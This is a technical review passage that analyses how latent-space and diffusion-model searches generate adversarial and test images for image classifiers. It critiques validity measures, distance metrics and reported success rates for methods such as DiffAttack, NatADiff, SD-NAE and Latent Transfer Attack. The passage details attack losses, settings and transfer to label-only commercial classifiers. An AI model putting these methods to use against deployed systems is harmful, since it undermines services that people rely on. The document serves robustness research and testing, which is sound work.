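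The two studies' validity rates aren't directly comparable. Riccio and Tonella left disputed images out of the total, whereas Maryam and colleagues kept them in but did not count them as valid. The second method lowers the validity rate for Sinvad's house numbers from 90% to 67%.

### Why the score is least reliable for the best classifiers

An exhaustive search would stop at whichever of the three outcomes is nearest:

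Δz = min(d_error, d_class, d_invalid)

Here d_error is the latent distance to the nearest real error, d_class is the distance to the nearest image of a new class that the classifier labels correctly, and d_invalid is the distance to the nearest unrecognisable image that changes the prediction. Only d_error measures a weakness on recognisable inputs. Improving the classifier increases d_error but hardly affects d_class, which depends mainly on how the generator arranges the classes. Once d_error exceeds d_class, further improvement no longer shows in the score.

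Suppose the nearest real error to a starting digit is at distance 1.0 for classifier A and 3.0 for classifier B, but the generated image becomes a different digit at 1.2. The search returns 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, because it counts B's correct change of answer as an error. B's measured distance is then only 20% larger than A's, instead of three times as large. If B also changes its answer on an unrecognisable smudge at 0.9, its measured distance is smaller than A's.

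Under the isoperimetric limits, an accurate classifier's nearest error can be several times as far away as its nearest change of prediction.

In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found that inputs that fooled a high-quality classifier were more likely to be invalid. That study used DeepJanus, which alters digits by moving the control points of vector outlines, so it isn't direct evidence about latent spaces, but the pilot ratings of Zhao and colleagues suggest the same pattern. For a classifier as accurate as LeNet, the distance to the nearest fooling input may partly measure how far a digit can move before it no longer looks like the original digit.

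### The gap in a linear model

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* allows an exact calculation for a simple case. Let the sign of w·x be the true class and the sign of ŵ·x the prediction. The paper calls a change δ consistent if it alters the prediction but leaves the true score w·x exactly as it was. Such a change must be perpendicular to w, so the attacker can exploit only ŵ⊥, the part of ŵ that is perpendicular to w. In Euclidean length, the shortest consistent change is

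|ŵ·x| / ‖ŵ⊥‖

while the shortest change of any kind is |ŵ·x| / ‖ŵ‖. If θ is the angle between w and ŵ, the consistent change is 1/sin θ times as long. For normally distributed inputs with the same spread in every direction, the classifier's error rate is θ/π. The values below follow from these two formulas.

| Angle θ | Error rate | Shortest consistent change, relative to the shortest change of any kind |
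|---|---|---|
| 30° | 16.7% | 2 times as long |
| 10° | 5.6% | 5.8 times as long |
| 1° | 0.56% | 57 times as long |

An unrestricted search therefore understates the consistent distance by a factor that grows rapidly as the classifier improves.

However, keeping the true score exactly constant is a stricter condition than keeping the class. In this model, about half of the shortest unrestricted changes land in the thin wedge between the true boundary and the classifier's boundary. The true class has not changed there, so these are real errors. But when the angle between the boundaries is 1°, these inputs are typically only 1/57 as far from the true boundary as an ordinary input. If they were images, people would probably find them ambiguous. The paper therefore treats its consistent error rate as a lower limit on vulnerability to class-preserving changes, and the ordinary error rate under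 attack as an upper limit.

The paper also covers attacks in latent space, for inputs of the form x = Fz + u. The matrix F plays the part of the generator, u is random noise, and w now gives the true class from z. With P⊥ as the operation that removes the component along w, a consistent latent step of length ε exists if and only if

ε · ‖P⊥Fᵀŵ‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|

If x has more coordinates than z, ŵ can have large components that no latent step affects. These components respond to the noise u and tend to increase the right-hand side without increasing the left, so fewer latent attacks succeed. A classifier can then appear robust to latent steps but still be sensitive to changes the generator cannot make.

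### Class-specific generators

One way to keep the class fixed is to train a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did. This requires labelled training data, which the 2017 method didn't need. Separate generators also don't guarantee validity, because one trained only on 5s can still produce a shape that nobody would call a 5.

A conditional GAN needs only one generator for all classes. Maryam and colleagues always gave theirs the original class. Among its valid fooling images at the larger mutation size, people saw that class in 63% of handwritten digits, 50% of house numbers, 32% of teddy bear images and 23% of CIFAR-10 images. The search had selected these images for fooling a classifier, so the generator's random outputs probably match their class more often. But the evolutionary search of Nesmachnow and Toutouh also selects images that fool a classifier, so its attack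 counts may be inflated.

### Bounds on the latent vector

Another remedy is to keep the search in the part of latent space that the generator was trained on. Maryam and colleagues clamp each coordinate to the range observed in training, and report that preliminary experiments confirmed this was essential for validity. Their results include clamping, so it isn't enough on its own. Limiting each coordinate separately still allows very unusual combinations. In a normally distributed latent space of 100 dimensions, a typical vector has length 10, but limits of ±4 per coordinate permit lengths up to 40.

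Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad produced unrecognisable ImageNet pictures because it has no such bounds. Feature Perturbations has them, and all its ImageNet pictures were valid, but it still turned nearly half of its valid handwritten 5s into other digits.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested truncation, which pulls every latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

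w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1

One experiment mixed the truncated vector of an image with that of a rival class, using the smallest share of the rival that changed the prediction. People then checked 25 results per setting. For handwritten digits, they accepted 11 without truncation, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. For CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 without truncation to 17 at ψ = 0.6. With so few images, the best value of ψ is uncertain. Truncation also made the accepted digits more alike, as their average perceptual distance fell from 0.194 to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6.

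Truncation creates two problems for a robustness score. It multiplies every distance between latent vectors by ψ, so distances measured at different values of ψ are not comparable. It also replaces each starting image with a more typical one, and a classifier may be weakest on unusual images.

One example from Merabishvili and colleagues shows that the starting image needs checking too. People could not recognise the untruncated digit, although the classifier gave it the intended label. Truncation made the digit recognisable, but the classifier then misclassified it.

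Bounds can also fail because the generator is unreliable close to ordinary latent vectors. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, attacked VAEs without using a classifier. They used projected gradient descent to find nearby latent vectors whose outputs differed most from the original, or came closest to a chosen target. When the target was a completely black image and the limit was ε = 1.0, the attack made a VAE with ten latent dimensions turn handwritten digits almost entirely black. They attribute such failures partly to holes in latent space, which are regions where the decoder had too little training data to learn what to produce.

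The step may not have been small. Lu and Chen define ε as a Euclidean distance, but their algorithm takes the sign of each coordinate's gradient and then clips the result, a method that usually limits each coordinate separately. In ten dimensions, that would allow a total step of about 3.2, the length of a typical latent vector. But the reconstructions also deteriorated at ε = 0.5.

A search that follows a classifier's gradient may well enter such holes, because predictions can change easily on corrupted images. Lu and Chen found that autoencoders without random encoding were somewhat more robust on handwritten digits, but there was almost no difference on celebrity faces. Training the decoder on attacked latent vectors helped against weak attacks, but under strong attacks it made reconstructions worse by one of their two image-quality measures.

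### Automated validators

An automated validator rejects generated images that don't resemble the training data. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators, SelfOracle and Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV). Both use a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier, and reject an image if the VAE reconstructs it badly. SelfOracle sets its threshold from the spread of reconstruction errors on the training data. DAIV also needs a set of images clearly unlike the training data, and uses the threshold that best separates them from ordinary ones.

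On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images from all five programs, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. They did much worse on images from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, where both validators accepted all 26 images that raters agreed were invalid. SelfOracle also accepted all the valid images from these two programs, so it did no better than accepting everything. DAIV did worse, because it rejected 11 of the valid images.

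This isn't surprising, because a generator trained on the same data produces the textures and edges that the validator's VAE has learned to reconstruct. Some of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures were incoherent patchworks of these features and meant nothing to people.

The validators also made the opposite mistake. DeepXplore, a program that alters pixels directly, often changed the black background of handwritten digits. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people judged valid, and accepted all 18 that people judged invalid.

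Neither validator checks whether the class has changed. A second classifier could, but it would also make mistakes, possibly on the same images.

Later work still uses these tools. *XMutant* (2025) uses SelfOracle for images and ChatGPT for film reviews, but also has people judge both validity and class. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) instead trains its validator with active learning, in which the program selects examples for people to label. This could teach a validator what people recognise, but each kind of image would need new labels.

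### Human raters

People can judge both validity and class, but they are slow. Comparing 80 classifiers on 100 digits each would produce 8,000 images, and two ratings per image would require 16,000 judgements. If raters find that an image isn't a real error, the tester still doesn't know how far away the nearest real error is.

Dropping cases whose image was rejected would bias the score against good classifiers, because the remaining cases are those with a real error close by. Continuing the search beyond the rejected image would be better. If that is impractical, the tester can record the distance to that image as a rough lower limit on d_error, provided the search was thorough enough to make a nearer error unlikely.

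People also disagree, most often about images near the border between classes. Searching against an accurate classifier produces such images, because the search stops just beyond the classifier's decision boundary, close to where people's own judgements change. Riccio and Tonella discarded about a quarter of the house numbers from the two latent-space programs because raters disagreed about validity. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets raters answer "Unsure" and reports the share of such answers as an ambiguity score, separately from class preservation and realism. This is more informative than discarding disputed images, because a classifier that changes its answer only where people are unsure is behaving much as they do.

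## What changes when the generator is a diffusion model?

Diffusion models have brought latent-space search to classifiers that sort photographs into a thousand classes. A diffusion model builds each image in tens or hundreds of small steps, so a search can intervene at several places, and at some of them it can still minimise a distance. Steering the steps themselves produces an image that fools the classifier but doesn't measure how far away the nearest such image is.

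### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training mixes a clean image z₀ with normally distributed noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, T, where only noise is left. A network ε_θ receives the noisy image and the step number and learns to predict the noise. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

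ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

When z_t is mostly noise, this estimate is poor, so the model moves only a little way towards it. In DDIM, a widely used procedure, the next and slightly cleaner image is

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(z_t, t)

Deterministic DDIM turns pure noise into a finished image in 20 to 200 denoising steps. It adds no new randomness along the way, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. The whole chain of steps is therefore a generator, and the starting noise is its latent vector.

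Stable Diffusion, the model behind most of these searches, runs this process on a compressed code. An autoencoder turns a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, with 196,608 colour values, into a code of 4,096 numbers. The denoising takes place in that code, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. A text prompt influences every step. Each word becomes a list of numbers called a token embedding, a text encoder combines these into a text embedding, and the network predicts the noise once with it and once without. Guidance then exaggerates the difference that the prompt y makes, usually with ω above 1:

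ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + ω [ε_θ(z_t, t, y) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

| Where the search intervenes | What "nearest" can mean | Where the notion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise, or a partly noised photograph | Length of the step in the noise | The same length has different effects at different noise levels |
| Autoencoder's code | Length of the step in the code, or the pixel change after decoding | The decoder also accepts codes that no photograph would produce |
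| Embedding of the class word | Distance from the word's original embedding | A small step can change pose, colours and background together |
| Denoising steps | Strength of the steering, or the amount of noise added first | The search doesn't minimise either |

### Searching the starting noise

This search is the closest to the original 2017 search, and the isoperimetric limits still apply. If a classifier fails to give the prompted class for 5% of the images generated from a prompt, the median distance to such a failure is again at most 1.64. That is small compared with 64, the typical length of a vector of 4,096 numbers.

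Finding the failure is harder than with a GAN. The classifier's gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which requires the computer to keep the intermediate results of all of them. It also multiplies one matrix of derivatives per step, so the product can become enormous or vanish. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, avoid this with a shortcut. They write the finished image x₀ as the starting noise x_N minus N small movements:

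x₀ = x_N − (1/N) Σ u(x_i, i/N), summed over i = 1, …, N

Here u is the velocity that the network assigns to the image at each noise level. Their method runs all N steps forward, but when it computes the gradient of the loss J it treats every velocity except the first, at i = N, as a constant. What remains is

∇J ≈ (I − (1/N) ∂u/∂x_N)ᵀ ∇J(x₀)

This cuts the computation by about 90%. With 50 steps, the matrix in brackets is close to the identity unless u is very sensitive to the noise. The search then moves the starting noise in much the same direction as a pixel-space attack would move the image, but denoising still turns the result into a realistic picture.

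Dou and colleagues' bound on the error of this approximation assumes that one pass of their update shrinks any difference between two denoising paths. But the update copies the starting noise unchanged, so a difference there can't shrink, and only experiments support the approximation. In a test that edited faces to match a prompt, it matched the prompts better than two methods with full gradients and changed the faces less. To make adversarial examples, Dou and colleagues cap the change to each coordinate of the starting noise, which limits the distance but doesn't minimise it. They attack ResNet-50 on ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels.

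When the search starts from a photograph, the photograph is usually inverted by running the DDIM steps backwards. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack as inverting the photograph this way, then adjusting the result by following a classifier's gradient back through the denoising. DiffAttack's loss also includes two terms that act on the diffusion model's attention maps, one to weaken the link between the image and its label and the other to preserve the image's structure.

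Inversion can stop before it reaches pure noise. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) stops at step 20 of 50 and changes only the coarse, low-frequency part of the partly noised code. Its loss rewards misclassification and penalises LPIPS, the perceptual distance. Each of the 20 updates moves a coefficient by 0.01, so no coefficient can move by more than 0.2. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 97.7% of photographs, and the altered images fooled ten other classifiers 62.7% of the time on average.

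In Pan and colleagues' test of the components, restricting the change to low frequencies made it less visible, with LPIPS falling from 0.159 to 0.138, but lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%. That drop conflicts with their claim that the restriction helps the images transfer to other classifiers. The depth of the inversion also matters. Starting at step 24 raised LPIPS above the limit of 0.14 that Pan and colleagues had set, and a shallower start made the attack transfer less well.

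### Searching the autoencoder's code

*Latent Transfer Attack*, from March 2026, uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and runs no denoising at all. It encodes a photograph x and adjusts the code z to minimise

−E[CE(f(τ(D(z))), y)] + λ · mean(max(|D(z) − x| − ε, 0))

D is the decoder, y the correct label and CE the classifier's cross-entropy loss. The first term averages this loss over random resizings and crops τ, so that the attack still works after other classifiers preprocess the image. The second term penalises each pixel value that changes by more than ε = 16/255, with a weight λ of 10. The search takes 150 gradient steps and smooths the change to the code after every tenth step. It starts from the photograph's code but measures closeness only in pixels.

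Images made with ResNet-50's gradients fooled ResNet-50 every time. They fooled eight other classifiers 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 82.2% for the best competing method. (The published average of 89.9% includes ResNet-50.) The advantage was largest on vision transformers.

The pixel limit of 16/255 barely constrains the search. If every pixel value exceeded it by 10/255, the penalty would be only about 0.39, and the cross-entropy can rise by much more. The reported image quality implies a root-mean-square change of about 20/255, so some values must have exceeded the limit. Images made with VGG-16, an older network, changed by about 29/255 and had the highest success rate, 98.4%. Most of the rival attacks changed the photographs by 11/255 to 14/255. Some of the gain in transfer may therefore come from larger changes and not from the choice of latent space. Encoding and decoding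 a photograph without any attack changes it by about 13/255, so a strict limit would leave little room for changes made by the search.

The paper also tested budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, and the success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. Removing smoothing while keeping the other components had a far larger effect, raising the average rate from 89.9% to 98.2% and making the images visibly worse.

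Eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of untouched photographs to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and only 19.0% of the latent-code attack's images. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to show that the latent-code attack's changes are noticeable.

### Searching the word for the class

An earlier method, *SD-NAE* (2023), keeps the starting noise fixed and changes the meaning of one word. For the prompt "A high-quality image of cat", it takes the token embedding e of "cat" and looks for a nearby embedding ê that minimises

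L(f(G(z; ê))) + λ · R(ê, e)

L is low when the classifier f is wrong, and R measures how far the embedding has moved. In practice the method sets λ to 0 and keeps ê close to e by taking only a few steps.

The target was again ResNet-50. The researchers used a reduced version of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 100 random ImageNet classes, and kept the 25 classes that ResNet-50 classified with at least 90% accuracy. From these they chose ten that are easy to recognise, such as broccoli, gorilla and microphone, and for each they prepared 20 starting vectors whose images ResNet-50 classified correctly. A run counted as a success if any of its 20 gradient steps produced an image that fooled the classifier but, in the researchers' own judgement, still showed the right class. Of the 200 runs, 43.5% succeeded.

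Changing the whole text embedding succeeded 20% of the time, and changing the starting noise 10%. *SD-NAE* attributes the low figure for noise to the many denoising steps between the noise and the classifier, but the step size may matter as much. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 20 steps, the optimiser moves each number by roughly 0.02 at most. This is small relative to the starting noise, whose values have a standard deviation of 1, but the values in a token embedding are typically only a few hundredths. If all three searches used the same settings, the search over the word's token embedding could make a much larger relative change.

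The successful images differed from the originals in colour, background, viewing angle and pose, and some were absurd. Two embeddings can therefore be close together even when their pictures look different. The distance between them measures how far the instruction has moved, in a space that training has organised around language. A follow-up, *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024), searches the same embedding with updates that carry over part of the previous step.

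### Steering the denoising steps

At each denoising step, a search can push the image towards a class the classifier should not choose. Used alone, the classifier's gradient produces an image that looks almost the same as the one the model would have generated without it. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, argue that the difference amounts to an ordinary small perturbation, because the nearest way to fool the classifier is usually an imperceptible one. They wanted images that contain real features of the wrong class, as many natural mistakes do, so they steer towards the overlap of the two classes:

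ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t) + ω(1 − μ) · v_true + μρ · v_both − sβ_t · g

Here v_true is the change in the predicted noise caused by a prompt for the true class, and v_both is the change caused by a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". The number μ sets the balance between v_true and v_both, and ρ scales v_both. The last term adds the classifier's gradient g with strength s, where β_t is the noise level.

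An ordinary classifier can't classify a noisy image, so Collins and colleagues compute g on the decoded estimate of the clean image. They also average the classifier's scores over transformed copies, which weakens perturbations that work only at exact pixel positions. At some steps, the algorithm adds noise back and denoises again to repair the image. If the finished image doesn't fool the classifier, the algorithm increases μ and s and tries again, which helps explain the high success rates on the classifier under attack.

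The table shows attacks that used ResNet-50's gradients. The second column of results is an average over eight other classifiers. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. FID is low when two sets of images have similar features.

| Images | Fool ResNet-50 | Fool other classifiers | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
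| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 94.7 |
| Projected gradient descent on pixels | 99.4% | 7.3% | – |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 76.8 |
| Classifier gradient alone, random wrong class | 99.6% | 31.4% | 92.4 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 95.9 |

The transfer rates are probably inflated. Using the classifier's gradient alone changes images about as little as a pixel attack does, and pixel attacks hardly transfer here. Yet the images it produces fool the other classifiers 31% of the time, almost regardless of which classifier supplied the gradient. The most likely reason is that classifiers mislabel around three in ten of these generated images even without an attack, because the images differ from ImageNet photographs. The main results don't include images generated without an attack, which would show whether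 this is right. The screening in *SD-NAE* supports this explanation, since the classifier fell below 90% accuracy on three quarters of the classes before any search began.

Collins and colleagues also claim that their images resemble natural errors more closely than images made with the classifier's gradient alone. This is true when the wrong class is chosen at random. When it is similar to the true class, which is where transfer is best, the images are no closer to ImageNet-A than ordinary photographs are. DiffAttack only slightly changes existing photographs, yet its FID is as good as that of the best version of NatADiff, so a low FID doesn't show that the mistakes have the same cause as natural ones. Collins and colleagues attribute DiffAttack's score to the low FID of the photographs it starts from, but in their own table those photographs have an FID of 94.7.

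None of these images has a latent distance. Somebody could generate images from the same starting noise with and without steering and compare them, but NatADiff does not search for the weakest steering that works. Minimising the steering might also bring back the imperceptible perturbations that the method was designed to avoid.

*TRAIL* (2025) starts from a photograph instead, adds noise for t* steps, and then steers the denoising. The larger t* is, the more the classifier's gradient can change the image and the further the result can move from the photograph. But t* is only a number of steps, so two images made with the same t* can differ from their originals by very different amounts. *ScoreAdv* (2025) combines two of the approaches: it steers the denoising, then uses the target classifier's gradient to adjust the starting noise before denoising again.

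### Memory and time

A GAN needs one pass through its network for each candidate image. NatADiff makes three noise predictions at each of 200 steps, so one image takes at least 600 passes. Random sampling is therefore impractical. At one second per image, the 805,000 candidates that Zhao and colleagues' simpler search would need for a typical digit would take more than nine days. Sampling with their settings would also give a poor result in 4,096 dimensions, typically stopping at about 14 times the true distance to a flat boundary, compared with about 2 times in 64 dimensions.

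The published diffusion methods use the classifier's gradients. A commercial service that returns only labels doesn't provide them, so to attack one, these methods have to use images made with another classifier's gradients.

Computing gradients through the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Pan and colleagues reduced the peak from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes by making each step exactly reversible. They process two copies of the latent code that update each other in turn, which lets them reconstruct each earlier state when the gradient needs it. This method requires more computation. *SD-NAE* needed about 22 gigabytes even for images of 128 by 128 pixels. NatADiff avoids the problem by computing a separate gradient at each step, through the current estimate of the clean image.

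| Method | Where it searches | Seconds per image | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Pixels | 0.3 | RTX 4090 |
| Classifier gradient alone | Denoising steps | 13.5 | RTX 4090 |
| NatADiff | Denoising steps | 103.1 | RTX 4090 |
| DiffAttack | Partly noised photograph | 14.2 | RTX 4090 |
| DiffAttack | Partly noised photograph | 68.4 | V100 |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | Autoencoder's code | 38.1 | V100 |
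| *SD-NAE* | Class word | about 60 | 24 GB card |

DiffAttack appears twice because two papers timed it. Their times differ by a factor of almost five, so speeds can be meaningfully compared only within one paper.

### What the better images buy

The main gain is that people can recognise the images found by a search against an ImageNet classifier. Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 of their images each, from 148 easily identified classes. Participants chose the true class 91% of the time, the wrong class 7% and neither 2%. Maryam and colleagues' raters confirmed far fewer diffusion images, but they had to name the class themselves. Collins and colleagues' participants chose between the two intended classes and "neither", so an image that contained both objects could count as a success.

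Strong steering can make an image's intended label wrong. As Collins and colleagues raised the steering strength, μ, from 0 to 0.5, the average success rate over all nine classifiers, including ResNet-50, rose from 52.1% to 69.5%. But at high values, some images showed both objects and others showed only the object from the wrong class, so a classifier that named that class was correct. They settled on 0.2, where the success rate was 56.8%. The best value varied between pairs of classes, so no single setting keeps the label correct for every pair.

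Success rates are also a poor guide to which method is best, because the methods allow different kinds of change. Pan and colleagues penalise perceptual distance, *Latent Transfer Attack* sets a loose limit on pixel changes, *SD-NAE* limits how far a word's embedding can move, and NatADiff has no original image to stay close to. A method that permits larger changes will usually fool more classifiers.

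Even a single method's success rate varies from paper to paper. Three of these papers test DiffAttack images, made using ResNet-50, on an Inception-v3 network. Collins and colleagues report that 47.1% of the images fooled it and *Latent Transfer Attack* reports 47.0%, but Pan and colleagues report 69.0%. Part of the gap comes from counting photographs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, which make up 19.5% of the photographs in Pan and colleagues' test and 7.6% in Collins and colleagues'.
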